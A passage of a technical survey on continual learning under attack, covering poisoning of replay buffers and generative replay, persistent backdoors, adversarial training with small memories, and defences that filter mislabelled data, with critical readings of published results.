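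Both of these attacks require examples of the old task. *BrainWash* (Abbasi et al., 2024) needs only the current weights and the data of the most recent task. Like the other two, it was demonstrated on methods that restrict weight changes, so the results don't show whether it works against methods that replay a buffer of real images.

### How a clean buffer changes the attack

Experience replay adds the gradient r from stored examples to every step, so the old loss changes by about −η(g · h) − η(g · r). Suppose the buffer represents the old data perfectly, so that r equals g. Suppose also that the attacker alters a fifth of the new images so that their gradients equal −g, and that the other new images don't affect the old loss. Then g · h is −0.2‖g‖² and g · r is ‖g‖², so the old loss still falls. For it to rise, the altered images' gradients would have to be more than five times as long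 as g.

That can easily happen while g is small. But once the attack raises the old loss, the gradient on the stored images grows and counteracts the attack more strongly. EWC has no such correction, because its penalty depends on how far the weights have moved, not on whether the network still classifies old images correctly.

The protection is weaker when the buffer is tiny. A network can fit a few stored images perfectly while its accuracy on the rest of the class falls, as in Chaudhry and colleagues' experiment with ten digits. r then stays near zero and does little to counter the attack. A large clean buffer should therefore weaken these attacks much more than a buffer with one image per class. Neither of Ditzler's two papers tests this.

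ER-ACE should also block part of the attack. The gradient u includes changes to the old classes' vectors in the final layer, which lower the score of the correct class and raise that of a wrong one. New images cannot produce this part of the gradient under ER-ACE, because their loss leaves out old classes that are not in the batch. The attack would have to work through the earlier layers, which all classes share. ER-ACE would not give this protection on rotated digits, where every task has the same ten classes.

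Mislabelled old images are a more direct threat, but a replay buffer can supply many more correctly labelled ones. Suppose each step uses ten new and ten replayed images, with reservoir sampling and five equal tasks. During the fifth task, an average of at least two replayed images per step come from the first task, with correct labels. If 1% of the new images are mislabelled examples of the first task, they appear an average of 0.1 times per step, so correct labels outnumber wrong ones by at least 20 to one.

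With 1% mislabelled images, generative replay's accuracy on Split MNIST fell to 22.9%, even though it should have had a similar advantage. One possible reason is that the mislabelled images were the only real images of old digits in the later tasks. The network could have learned to label generated zeros correctly and real zeros incorrectly, and the test images are real. With a buffer of real images, it could not make that distinction. But this explanation doesn't fit Split CIFAR-10, where the attack had almost no effect even though generated images should be easiest to tell from real ones.

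The ratio of labels also overstates the protection if the network trains for many epochs on a small buffer. One percent of a Split MNIST task is about 120 images. A buffer might hold only 40 images from the first task, and a large network can memorize both sets. It would then classify unseen digits by which set they resemble more.

### Poisoning what a generator remembers

Kang, Shi and Zhang (2023), in *Poisoning Generative Replay in Continual Learning to Promote Forgetting*, attacked generative replay by poisoning the task that the model is currently learning. The damage appears only after the next task begins. They describe this as the first poisoning attack to promote catastrophic forgetting, although Li and Ditzler had published one a year earlier.

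The attacker wants the network to classify clean images of the current task correctly while that task lasts, so that nobody notices a problem, and then to forget the task despite replay. Simply mislabelling a quarter of the images does not achieve the first aim. In Kang and colleagues' test on Split MNIST, accuracy on the current task fell below 20% from the second task onward.

The attack therefore combines the wrong labels with a backdoor trigger, a faint pattern that differs from image to image. During the task, the network learns to give the wrong label to images with the pattern and the right label to images without it. Clean test images do not contain the pattern, so accuracy stays high. The generator then learns to imitate the poisoned images, but it reproduces the irregular pattern badly while still attaching the wrong labels. In later tasks, the network trains on mislabelled images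 that no longer have the pattern, so it learns to misclassify the old classes.

When the attacker mislabelled 25% of the images in this way and added a pattern to another 15% but left their labels correct, accuracy on past Split MNIST tasks fell to around 25%. Accuracy on the current task stayed near 100%. On Split CIFAR-10, accuracy on past tasks fell to 0%, the same as without replay. The attack depends heavily on the amount of poison, since with 5% of each kind, accuracy on past digits stayed above 70%. But the same amount reduced it to 35% when the attacker prepared the images on a network of a different design from the victim's. A less accurate copy of the victim's network should not make the attack stronger, so the gap probably comes from large variation between runs or some other difference between the two set-ups.

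Kang and colleagues also checked whether the generator loses the pattern. They trained a detector to recognize it and varied the share of the generator's training images that contained it. When 90% of the training images contained the pattern, only about 40% of the generated images did. With a fixed white square in the corner instead, the two shares stayed almost equal. These results are good evidence for their explanation.

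The attack probably would not make experience replay forget, because a buffer returns the same image that entered it, with the pattern intact. Kang and colleagues state that if replay is exact, the later network learns the same backdoor as the earlier one and still classifies clean images of the old task correctly. The attack then leaves a lasting backdoor instead of causing forgetting. Their result therefore depends on a generator or another form of storage that loses fine detail. Heavy compression of stored images might have a similar effect, but their experiments do not include it.

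### Wrong labels in the buffer itself

*Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (Ariffin, Haris and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack directly on a replay buffer. The network classifies records of computer traffic as harmless or as one of seven types of attack. It learns these eight classes in four stages of two, and between stages it keeps a random 1%, 5% or 10% of each class's training records. Training mixes the stored records with the new data under the same loss, which makes this a form of experience replay.

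The attacker can write to the buffer but cannot see or change the network. At the end of each stage, the attacker gives every stored record a wrong label, chosen at random from the other classes in the buffer. The paper's "poison rates" of 1%, 5% and 10% are the storage budgets. In every attacked run, 100% of the stored labels are wrong.

The table shows the results after the last stage. Macro-F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that averages over the classes with equal weight. Missed records and false alarms both lower it. The sizes follow from the published class counts and cover the six older classes in the buffer during the last stage.

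| Share of each class stored | Stored records | Accuracy (%) | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | – | 99.95 | 0.996 |
| 1%, all labels wrong | about 6,800 | 0.53 | 0.207 |
| 5%, all labels wrong | about 34,000 | 0.52 | 0.224 |
| 10%, all labels wrong | about 68,000 | 0.52 | 0.208 |

In the second row, all of the replayed data is wrong, and it makes up far more than 1% of the training data. The last stage has only 3,545 new training records, so even the smallest buffer supplies about two thirds of what the model trains on, and the largest supplies 95%. The experiment shows, unsurprisingly, that a fully corrupted buffer ruins the model, but it shows very little about an attacker who can change only a few labels. By the earlier arithmetic for replay under wrong labels, flipping 1% of the labels would mostly lower the network's confidence.

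Random flipping was also more harmful here than random labels would have been. If the attacker drew labels from all classes, including the correct one, the network would learn to predict at random and would still sometimes be right. Flipping never assigns the correct label, so replay trains the network to put every old record in a wrong class, which is why accuracy on the old classes fell almost to zero.

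The simplest reading of Ariffin and colleagues' figures is that the poisoned model learned the newest classes from correctly labelled incoming data and confused the old ones with each other. The two newest classes make up 1,181 of the 227,723 test records, or 0.52%, and a model that classified only those records correctly would have the reported accuracy. To reach the reported macro-F1 of 0.207 over eight classes, the model must have recognized about two classes well and assigned few other records to them. Ariffin and colleagues conclude instead that it assigns almost everything to a single class and cannot fit even the newest data, but a model that assigned every record to one of the two newest classes would have a macro-F1 of about 0.001.

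Their measure of intransigence doesn't show whether the poisoned model could still learn new tasks, because it subtracts the model's overall accuracy from that of a jointly trained model, and forgetting alone can make that difference very large. Chaudhry and colleagues' definition compares accuracy on only the newest task, and the poisoned model probably did well by that measure. The attack destroyed the model's stability but left its plasticity mostly intact.

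The study used only one dataset and one random seed, which matters little for a drop from 99.95% to 0.5%. But the damage also depends on repeated access. Ariffin and colleagues write that corrupting the buffer once disables the detector, but their attacker flips the labels in the whole buffer again after every stage. If the attacker left after the first stage, later classes would enter the buffer with correct labels.

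In these experiments, iCaRL was tested only on clean data, where it reached 87.7% accuracy. The same corruption would very likely ruin it too, through a different mechanism. If every label were wrong, each class's exemplar list would contain no images of that class, so the mean nearest to an image would usually belong to another class. ER-ACE has no special protection either, because it uses the ordinary replay loss.

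### Whether backdoors survive replay

A backdoor is something the network has learned, so ordinary forgetting can erase it. Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, placed three well-known backdoors in the first of five CIFAR-10 tasks. The network used Learning without Forgetting (LwF), which stores no examples. All three failed after two or three more tasks. Heat maps over the images showed the network's attention moving from the trigger back to the object.

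Guo and colleagues then designed two backdoors to last. Both require the attacker to do more than poison data. In the first, the attacker tampers with the code that computes the loss for every task. In the second, the attacker controls the training of a single task, and all later training is clean. The second is a realistic threat to anyone who downloads a trained network and continues to train it.

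The second type relies on the fact that neurons important for old tasks tend to change little during continual learning. Guo and colleagues tracked 200 neurons that were important for the first task and 200 chosen at random. Over the next four tasks, the important neurons changed by an average of 0.05 and the random ones by 0.36. If a backdoor depends on the same stable neurons as useful old knowledge, a method that preserves that knowledge will tend to preserve the backdoor too.

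With a fixed trigger in the first task, this backdoor usually made the network give the attacker's chosen answer more than 90% of the time. Guo and colleagues tested six continual-learning methods, two of which use replay. On the smaller of their two networks, the average success rate was 90.7% with the replay methods and 90.6% with the other four, so replay gave no visible protection.

The paper does not test experience replay, ER-ACE or iCaRL. The two replay methods it does test, generative replay and A-GEM, are not close substitutes for experience replay. Generative replay learned two of the three datasets badly even without an attack, with 22% to 64% accuracy. A-GEM stores real examples but never trains on them directly.

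Joint training on stored examples probably makes an ordinary backdoor, which needs only poisoned data, harder to forget. If 5% of the images in the first CIFAR-10 task carry a trigger and a wrong label, a 500-slot reservoir still holds about five of them after five tasks. With ten replayed images per step, a triggered image is then replayed about once every ten steps. LwF quickly lost the three backdoors, but it had no triggered examples to replay, so this result is weak evidence about what would happen with a buffer.

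Kang and colleagues' experiments support the idea that replay preserves a backdoor when the replayed images reproduce its trigger. They trained a generator on images of which 25% had a fixed white square and a wrong label, then trained a new network from scratch on only the generated images. The square changed the new network's answer in essentially every test. When they used an irregular pattern that the generator could not reproduce, the attack's success rate fell to zero. A buffer of real images reproduces both kinds of trigger exactly, so on this evidence it should preserve both.

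An attacker with access to the memory can also plant the backdoor there. Ariffin and colleagues changed the timing values of some stored traffic records and labelled them as harmless, so that later attacks with the same timing would get past the detector. Overall accuracy was 99.9% with the 1% buffer and 97.8% with the 10% buffer. The attack with the 10% buffer is easier to notice than the accuracy suggests, because 97.8% means about 5,000 additional errors on the test set.

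Their success rates are less reliable. Six of the nine are between 95% and 100%, but the other three are 150%, 199% and 220%, and a share of records cannot exceed 100%. Ariffin and colleagues divided the increase in errors over a clean model by the number of records they had changed, instead of counting triggered records directly. They explain that repeated use of the same class and ordinary variation between models inflated the result. The six plausible values come from the same calculation. The attacker also plants new triggers after each stage, so the experiment shows that a network can learn a backdoor from its buffer, but not how long the backdoor would last if the attacker stopped.

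If a stored image contains the trigger, correcting its label would make experience replay and ER-ACE train the network against the backdoor. This would not work in iCaRL as published, because distillation would still train the new network to reproduce the old network's response to the trigger.

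## Adversarial examples at test time and in training

Evasion attacks usually use PGD to alter the images that a trained model has to classify, without changing its training data or buffer. Ordinary image classifiers almost always fail under these attacks, so continual learning can hardly make them less robust. The usual defense is to train on adversarial examples, but this works much less well when the network has only a small buffer of old images. Two recent methods use similar examples to reduce forgetting.

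### Attacks on finished models

In *Susceptibility of Continual Learning Against Adversarial Attacks* (2023, first released in 2022), Khan, Zaidi and colleagues attacked eight methods trained on handwritten digits. In task-incremental and domain-incremental learning, they tested two versions of deep generative replay, LwF and four methods without replay. iCaRL was the only method that stored real examples and the only one they tested in class-incremental learning, where it learned two digits first and then one more at each step.

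The three attacks were PGD, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and the Carlini-Wagner attack (CW). FGSM is the one-step version of PGD, with a step of size ε. CW searches for the smallest change that gives another class the highest score. The table shows iCaRL's accuracy in percent.

| | No attack | FGSM | PGD | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards any wrong digit | 90.4 | 0.5 | 3.7 | 0.1 |
| Towards a chosen digit | 90.4 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 10.0 |

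The paper's caption describes the attack figures as decreases in accuracy, but they only make sense as the accuracy remaining after the attack. If an attack always produces the chosen digit, the network still correctly classifies the tenth of the images that already show that digit, which matches the 10.0% under CW. The task-incremental table, however, seems to report decreases. Its CW figure for generative replay is 99.5%, the same as the accuracy without an attack, so it must be a decrease unless the attack had no effect. The tables therefore can't show whether iCaRL is easier to fool than generative replay.

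iCaRL's nearest-mean rule gives it no special protection, because an attacker can follow the gradient of μ_c · f(x) as easily as the gradient of an output layer.

Khan and colleagues report that networks were easier to fool on old tasks than on recent ones. This is plausible, because a network that has partly forgotten a class scores it above the others by a smaller margin, so a smaller change to the image is enough to alter the prediction. But the paper does not separate a task's age from the accuracy already lost on it, and images that the network misclassifies even without an attack also count as fooled.

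The paper also concludes that continual learning is especially vulnerable, but doesn't compare it with joint training. Mi, Tang and colleagues (2025) made that comparison on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Robust Memory-Based Continual Learner*. Under PGD, a jointly trained network had 0.00% accuracy and experience replay with 200 stored images had 0.27%. Both were near zero, so learning in sequence did no visible extra harm.

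Bunzel and Schwarte (2025), in *Evasion Attacks in Continual Learning*, attacked class-incremental models on CIFAR-10 with FGSM and PGD, and found that adversarial examples generated during training largely remained effective as the model learned further classes. Kim and Lee (2025), in *Exploring Cross-Stage Adversarial Transferability in Class-Incremental Continual Learning*, also study transfer from earlier stages of a model to later ones. An attacker who copied the model once could therefore keep using the copy to generate adversarial examples after several updates. This persistence is not very surprising, since methods against forgetting are designed to keep the network's responses to old images the same.

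### Adversarial training with a buffer

Adversarial training runs an attack inside the training loop. For each image x with label y, the program finds the change δ that raises the loss most, within a limit ε, and then trains on the changed image with its correct label:

minimize over θ the average of max ℓ(θ, x + δ, y), with every pixel of δ at most ε.

With experience replay, the program does this for both new and stored images. The buffer keeps the original images, and the program computes fresh changes at every step.

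Mi and colleagues tested this on class-incremental CIFAR-10, split into five tasks, with ε = 8/255. Experience replay trained for 50 epochs per task. The table gives final accuracy in percent on clean test images and robust accuracy, which is the accuracy on images attacked with 20 steps of PGD. Buffer sizes are totals over all classes.

| | Ordinary training: clean | Ordinary training: robust | Adversarial training: clean | Adversarial training: robust |
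|---|---|---|---|---|
| No buffer | 19.7 | 5.2 | 19.3 | 15.7 |
| Experience replay, 200 images | 48.8 | 0.3 | 28.2 | 17.9 |
| Experience replay, 5,120 images | 83.3 | 0.1 | 61.9 | 27.3 |
| DER++, 200 images | 65.6 | 0.2 | 45.4 | 14.5 |
| DER++, 5,120 images | 85.7 | 1.5 | 68.7 | 27.0 |
| Joint training | 91.8 | 0.0 | 79.3 | 50.9 |

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy even in joint training, here by 12.5 points. In the four replay runs, it lowered clean accuracy by 17 to 21 points and improved robustness much less than in joint training. With 200 stored images, experience replay was only 2.2 points more robust than a network without a buffer. A network that recognized only the last two classes could score up to 20%, so most of the 17.9% probably came from the newest task.

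Most of the extra loss in accuracy came from forgetting. With the small buffer, forgetting on clean images rose from 60.0 to 80.6 points. If accuracy on each task peaked just after training on it, that peak fell only from about 97% to 93%. DER++ forgot less than experience replay but also learned less robustness. Under the same assumption, its robust accuracy just after each task was about 43%, compared with 73% for experience replay.

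When the model was given the task label, experience replay with 200 images kept 84.5% clean and 44.3% robust accuracy. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from distinguishing classes from different tasks while resisting an attack.

### Why adversarial training speeds up forgetting

Training on a new image lowers each old class's score in proportion to its probability. PGD lowers the probability of the correct class, which raises the total probability of the wrong classes. If the image is new, much of that increase can go to old classes, and training then lowers their scores more.

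The table shows this with invented scores for an image of class 3, when classes 1 and 2 are old. The last row shows the effect of a correction that Mi and colleagues propose, explained below.

| | Class 1 (old) | Class 2 (old) | Class 3 (correct) | Class 4 (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, clean image | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Gradient, clean image | 0.04 | 0.02 | −0.11 | 0.04 |
| Score, altered image | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
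| Gradient, altered image | 0.64 | 0.03 | −0.76 | 0.09 |
| Gradient, altered image, with correction | 0.21 | 0.01 | −0.43 | 0.21 |

The network had almost finished learning the clean image, so training on it barely pushed class 1 down. Training on the altered image pushed class 1 down about 14 times as hard. Stored images of class 1 push the other way, but a buffer of 200 holds few of them.

Mi and colleagues assume in their derivation that the attack raises the probability of every old class. It might raise the probability of class 4 instead, so the assumption only tends to hold. They measured consistently larger gradients from altered images than from clean ones during training. This supports the explanation, but the overall size of a gradient doesn't show how much of it falls on old classes.

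Adversarial training can also cause forgetting when the classes stay the same. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) shows that when new kinds of attack arrive over time, simply fine-tuning a network on a new attack weakens its robustness to earlier ones.

### Misleading gradients from a small memory

Mi and colleagues identify a further problem, which they call gradient obfuscation. Overfitting to a few stored images distorts the network's gradients around the old classes. PGD follows those gradients, so it produces poor adversarial examples, and training on them does little to prepare the network for real attacks.

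Their evidence is that the gradients of the continually trained network pointed in rather different directions from those of a jointly trained robust network. The two sets of gradients agreed more closely when the memory held 5,120 images than when it held 200. This is weak evidence on its own, because two networks can have different gradients without either set being misleading.

A better test is an attack that doesn't use gradients. If gradients conceal weaknesses, such an attack should succeed more often than PGD. The paper's Supplementary Materials report results for RayS, which uses only the network's answers. The network tested combined experience replay with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that adds to the ordinary loss on clean images a penalty for changes in the output under attack. With 200 stored images, its accuracy was 15.7% under PGD, but its "defense success rate" against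 RayS was only 7.6%. With 5,120 images, the figures were 16.3% and 17.9%. The paper doesn't define "defense success rate", but if it means accuracy, these results fit the claim that a small memory causes the problem.

### Correcting scores and storing robust examples

Mi and colleagues' first remedy subtracts a number v_c from the score of each class during training:

v_c = −log(n_c / N) − α_c,

where n_c is the number of training examples of class c, N is the total over all classes and α_c is an adjustable setting. Rare classes get a larger v_c. Old classes are rare because only the buffer contains them, so the correction lowers their scores the most. In the example above, subtracting 2 from both old scores reduces the push on class 1 from 0.64 to 0.21. For a stored image, the correction makes the new classes relatively stronger competitors, so training pushes them down harder. Future classes,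 which already have outputs in this network, get the average v of the classes seen so far.

ER-ACE is close to an extreme version of this correction that subtracts infinity from the scores of absent old classes on new images. Mi and colleagues compare X-DER, an extension of dark experience replay that also masks scores, to this extreme version and argue that such a large correction hinders new learning. Under adversarial training with 200 stored images, X-DER reached 34.0% clean accuracy and experience replay reached 28.2%, but X-DER's robust accuracy was a point lower.

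They did not test ER-ACE or iCaRL. A foreseeable problem with ER-ACE is that attacks computed from its loss would search only for changes that make a new image resemble another class in the same batch. The network would not be trained to resist changes towards absent old classes until the image entered the buffer.

The second remedy restricts which images enter the buffer. While altering a new image in ten steps of PGD, the program counts the steps, k, at which the network misclassifies it. Only images with k below 5 can enter the buffer, and the program chooses among them at random. An image that the network misclassifies early in the attack probably lies close to the boundary between two classes. Mi and colleagues want to exclude such images because they represent their class poorly. The rule needs no extra attacks, since adversarial training runs PGD anyway. On their hardware, both remedies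 together increased the time per epoch only from 356 to 358 seconds.

The table shows clean and robust accuracy in percent for class-incremental experience replay, with and without both remedies. CIFAR-100 was split into ten tasks of 10 classes each, and Tiny ImageNet into ten tasks of 20.

| | Adversarial training | With remedies | TRADES | With remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 200 images | 28.2 / 17.9 | 35.7 / 18.4 | 22.4 / 15.7 | 43.3 / 19.9 |
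| CIFAR-10, 5,120 images | 61.9 / 27.3 | 64.3 / 31.3 | 20.4 / 16.3 | 39.8 / 23.1 |
| CIFAR-100, 500 images | 11.9 / 5.7 | 24.1 / 7.1 | 7.6 / 5.4 | 23.2 / 9.9 |
| CIFAR-100, 2,000 images | 18.8 / 7.2 | 31.9 / 9.6 | 9.5 / 5.4 | 28.7 / 12.8 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 200 images | – | – | 5.5 / 2.0 | 7.4 / 2.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 5,120 images | – | – | 7.2 / 2.4 | 11.0 / 3.0 |

The remedies improved both clean and robust accuracy in every row, but clean accuracy usually rose far more. Even the best robust accuracy, 31.3%, is about 20 points below that of joint adversarial training. On Tiny ImageNet, the models have almost no robustness with or without the remedies. One of the gains is also uncertain, because a table in the supplement lists 47.7% clean accuracy for a run listed here at 35.7%, though the run's robust accuracy is almost the same in both places.

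Mi and colleagues emphasize that forgetting on attacked images fell by 34 points, from 65.0 to 30.8, for TRADES with 200 stored images. Final robust accuracy rose by only four points in the same runs. The usual identity relating forgetting to accuracy implies that robust accuracy just after each task fell from about 68% to 44%, so the network forgot less partly because it had learned less. Much like ER-ACE, the correction increases stability but reduces plasticity on new classes.

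Nearly all of the improvement came from the score correction. On CIFAR-10 with 200 images and TRADES, it raised clean accuracy by 15.5 points and robust accuracy by 2.9. Adding the storage rule raised robust accuracy by another 1.2 points, which is less than the variation between the three runs. Used alone, the storage rule did not improve class-incremental robustness, but it raised robust accuracy from 51.3% to 59.5% when the model was given the task label.

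### Moving stored images towards the new task

Kumari, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective Adversarial Replay for Continual Learning*, use adversarial examples to protect old classes, not to resist attacks. Their method, RAR, alters only stored images. Each training step works as follows:

1. Take a trial step on the incoming batch alone, which gives temporary weights θ′.
2. Draw ten stored images from the buffer.
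3. Pair each one with the incoming image of a different class whose features under θ′ are most similar.
4. Alter the stored image, within a limit ε, so that its features under θ′ move closer to those of its partner.
5. Return to the original weights θ and train on the incoming batch, the stored images and their altered versions, with the old labels unchanged.

The loss is

L(new) + λ L(altered) + (1 − λ) L(stored),

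where λ sets how much of the replay uses altered images. The trial weights θ′ are the ones that the network would have after training on new data without any replay. The altered image therefore shows where the new task is about to take over part of an old class.

Adversarial training on altered new images lowers the scores of old classes, while RAR has the opposite effect. Suppose a stored image of class 1 has scores of 2, 0, 3 and 0 after the alteration, so the network scores new class 3 highest. The gradient is −0.75 on the score of class 1 and 0.68 on the score of class 3, so training raises the old class's score and lowers the new one's. It does this where the network is most likely to confuse the two classes.

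The table compares RAR with plain experience replay and two other ways of altering stored images, random changes and GMED. The random changes have the same size limit as RAR's. GMED, an earlier method, alters each stored image according to how much its loss would rise after a trial step, without pairing it with a new image. All runs were single-pass and class-incremental. Each cell gives final accuracy in percent and forgetting in points.

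| | CIFAR-10, 200 images | CIFAR-10, 500 images | CIFAR-100, 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience replay | 25.7 / 51.3 | 31.9 / 39.0 | 26.0 / 17.1 |
| Random changes | 28.5 / 41.9 | 38.3 / 30.2 | 26.3 / 14.4 |
| GMED | 30.4 / 39.0 | 38.3 / 27.7 | 25.5 / 13.5 |
| RAR | 33.2 / 37.6 | 40.4 / 25.1 | 29.8 / 10.8 |

RAR was best in every column, but part of its advantage came from varying the stored images. On CIFAR-10 with 500 stored images, changing them at random gave 6.4 of the 8.5 points that RAR gained over plain replay. On CIFAR-100, random changes gave only 0.3 of 3.8 points, so the direction of the change accounts for nearly all the gain on that dataset.

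RAR improved on plain replay by forgetting much less, although it learned new tasks slightly less well. On CIFAR-10 with a buffer of 200 images, learning accuracy was about 63% for RAR and 67% for plain replay. Kumari and colleagues also tried blending pairs of stored images before altering them. Blending alone did not help experience replay with this buffer, but blending and RAR together reached 37.2% accuracy. These figures are for clean test images, so they don't show whether RAR also makes a network harder to fool.

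### Turning new images into stand-ins for old ones

*Adversarial Pseudo-replay for Exemplar-free Class-incremental Learning* (Honda, 2026) presents APR, a method that stores no old images. APR keeps a frozen copy of the old network, along with the mean and spread of each old class's features. Before each task, for each old class, it selects the 200 new images whose features under the old network are closest to that class's mean. It records only which images these are and how it cropped or recoloured them.

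During training, APR alters these images until the old network's features for them move close to the old class's mean. APR adds random noise to the mean so that the results vary. Unlike a PGD attack, this procedure doesn't limit the total change or keep pixels within the valid brightness range. The altered image only needs to produce the right features, so it doesn't have to be recognizable.

APR then uses distillation, training the new network to match the old network's outputs for old classes on both the original and the altered images. The original new images are poorly suited to this because they seldom produce a strong response for an old class, as in Javed and Shafait's example of whales and land animals. The altered images do produce such responses. APR never trains on the altered images with a class label. It trains on the original images with their correct labels and scores them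 only against new classes.

After each task, APR also uses altered images to estimate how far the features have moved, and shifts the stored class means to match. iCaRL doesn't need this correction because it can recompute its means from real exemplars.

Honda removed parts of the method in turn and tested it on 100 ImageNet classes split into ten tasks. The table shows final accuracy in percent when images are classified by either the nearest mean or the Mahalanobis distance, which also accounts for how widely each class spreads in each direction.

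| | Nearest mean | Mahalanobis | Relative training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stand-ins | 57.9 | 60.5 | 0.48 |
| Selected images, unaltered | 56.6 | 58.9 | 0.66 |
| Selected images, altered | 61.0 | 62.9 | 1.00 |
| Altered, but class means not updated | 56.9 | 56.5 | 0.93 |

Using the selected images unaltered gave slightly worse results than not using them, so the alteration is essential. Updating the stored means matters about as much. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, APR ended at 57.9% accuracy, compared with 53.3% for the best earlier method in Honda's tests.

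APR is less useful when the network has already learned good features. In a test on Tiny ImageNet where the first of 11 tasks contained half the classes, APR ended at 48.6%, while FeCAM, which freezes its features after the first task, reached 53.5%. APR is also slow. It took 31 hours on the ImageNet classes, while FeCAM took less than three.

### What separates these uses from attacks

All of these methods use a gradient to change the image, and the same mathematics can produce a helpful change or a harmful one. The methods differ in who makes the change and why, and in what the network then learns from the image.

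| | Who chooses the change | Image and training target | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | An attacker, after training | Test image, no training | Cause a wrong answer |
| Poisoning with altered images | An attacker, before the learner receives the data | New image, correct label | Make the trained model fail on clean images |
| Adversarial training | The learner, at every step | New or stored image, correct label | Keep the right answer under attack |
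| RAR | The learner, at every step | Stored image, old label | Keep old classes apart from new ones |
| APR | The learner, at every step | New image, the old network's outputs | Preserve responses to old classes |

Fowl and colleagues' attack showed that changes to training images can do harm even when the labels are correct. They fixed their changes before training, so the network could learn them as a reliable sign of the class. Adversarial training instead recomputes the change against the current weights at every step, so once the network starts to rely on a pattern, the next attack can remove or reverse it. RAR also trains on the unaltered stored images, which gives the network clean examples of the same classes.

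RAR and APR do not protect the learner from bad data, however, because neither checks for tampering. That is left to defences that clean the stream or the memory. If a stored image of a cat is labelled "dog", RAR will create more images around it and train on them with the same wrong label. APR, like distillation in iCaRL, can preserve the damage from an earlier attack.

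## Defences against poisoned streams and memories

A defence can act before an example enters the buffer, when the model predicts a class, after a whole task, or once someone has discovered the damage. Any of these defences can reject good data, which reduces plasticity. Researchers have mostly tested filters on random label errors, so the results are weaker evidence about deliberate attacks.

### Why a high loss is hard to interpret

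Many filters treat a high loss as a sign of a wrong label, because networks tend to fit correct labels before they memorize wrong ones. In continual learning, though, a correctly labelled example can also have a high loss because its class is new. Suppose the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.05 for a cat mislabelled "dog", and gives "deer" the same probability for a correctly labelled deer, because deer have only just appeared in the stream. The loss is −log 0.05, or about 3.0, in both cases, so a filter that rejects every example with a loss above 2 would remove both.

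This mistake would hurt ER-ACE most, because it relies on replay to separate new classes from old ones. When each batch contains only one class, the published version cannot learn from the deer images until some of them enter the buffer. Their loss would stay high, so the filter would keep rejecting them.

One defence is to wait before adding an example to replay memory. *Reinforced Interactive Continual Learning via Real-time Noisy Human Feedback* (2025) measures a margin, the score of the labelled class minus the highest score of any other class. As training continues, the margin should become positive for a correct label and stay low or negative for a wrong one. Examples wait in temporary buffers and move to replay only if two such checks agree. *SEED* (2026), a method for detecting malware, delays storage by one, three or eleven months because malware labels often become more accurate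 over time. During that delay, the model cannot replay examples of the newest threats.

Waiting too long is also a problem, because after many replays the network memorizes the wrong labels and their loss no longer stands out. *May the Forgetting Be with You* (2024) therefore alternates between epochs with replay and epochs without it. When replay stops, the loss on mislabelled examples tends to rise faster than the loss on clean ones, which makes the mislabelled examples easier to find. However, the network then trains on its buffer in only some epochs.

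Other examples can also provide evidence about a label. *Reliable Replay through Spatial Coherence in Online Continual Learning* (2026) uses an example's neighbours as well as its own loss. This improved three replay methods under moderate and high label noise, but with less noise the benefit depended on the method.

### Filtering by similarity

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2021), in *Continual Learning on Noisy Data Streams via Self-Purified Replay*, avoid using the loss at all. They first showed that wrong labels make experience replay forget faster, then built a filter called self-purified replay (SPR). It works as follows:

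1. New examples enter a delayed buffer, which holds 500 images on CIFAR-10.
2. When this buffer is full, a separate network trains on the images without their labels, and so learns which ones look alike.
3. Among the images that share a label, the program gives a high score to those that resemble many other high-scoring images.
4. It converts each score into a probability that the label is correct, and uses this probability to decide which images enter a second, purified buffer.

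The main network also trains on the images in both buffers, without using labels. To classify images, the program copies this network and trains the copy on the labelled images in the purified buffer.

The table shows final accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10, split into five tasks of two classes each. Random errors can give an image any other label, while paired errors give it the label of a similar class, such as "dog" for a cat. The last row gives the percentage of wrong labels left in the purified buffer, calculated from the published filtering rates.

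| | Random, 20% | Random, 40% | Random, 60% | Paired, 20% | Paired, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay with reservoir sampling | 19.6 | 18.5 | 16.8 | 28.9 | 25.2 |
| Label-free training, no filter | 40.1 | 31.4 | 22.4 | 44.1 | 43.2 |
| SPR | 43.9 | 43.0 | 40.0 | 44.5 | 43.9 |
| Wrong labels left by SPR | 5 | 12 | 27 | 6 | 16 |

At 20% random noise, most of the improvement came from training without labels, and the filter added only 3.8 points. At 60%, it added 17.6 points. With paired errors, it added less than a point.

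The filter also removes useful images. When every label was correct, it lowered accuracy from 47.4% to 44.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 88.9% to 85.5% on handwritten digits. The drop was larger on WebVision, a set of web photographs with naturally occurring label errors, where accuracy fell from 48.0% to 40.0%. Accuracy fell most on classes without a typical appearance. It dropped from 46.4% to 26.8% on "cinema", but rose from 52.4% to 55.0% on "frog". SPR is also slow, because its two networks train for 3,000 and 4,000 epochs.

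### Balancing purity and variety

A buffer that contains only typical images is clean but not very varied. Bang, Koh and colleagues (2022), in *Online Continual Learning on a Contaminated Data Stream with Blurry Task Boundaries*, try to balance the two aims. Their method, PuriDivER, gives each stored example the score

S = (1 − α) × loss + α × average similarity to stored examples with the same label.

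When a new example arrives at a full buffer, the program removes the example with the highest score, which is likely to be mislabelled, redundant or both. The setting α never exceeds 0.5 and falls when the average loss is high, so the method favours low-loss examples when the data looks noisy or difficult.

During training, the program divides the examples in the buffer into three groups. It keeps the labels of low-loss examples. If the network makes a confident prediction for a high-loss example, the program moves the example's label towards that prediction. It ignores the labels of the rest and trains the network only to give similar outputs for two altered versions of each image.

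The table shows final accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent, with 500 stored images.

| | Random, 20% | Random, 40% | Random, 60% | Paired, 20% | Paired, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reservoir sampling | 54.5 | 39.2 | 28.7 | 53.6 | 40.0 |
| PuriDivER's storage rule only | 61.8 | 55.4 | 46.9 | 60.6 | 46.4 |
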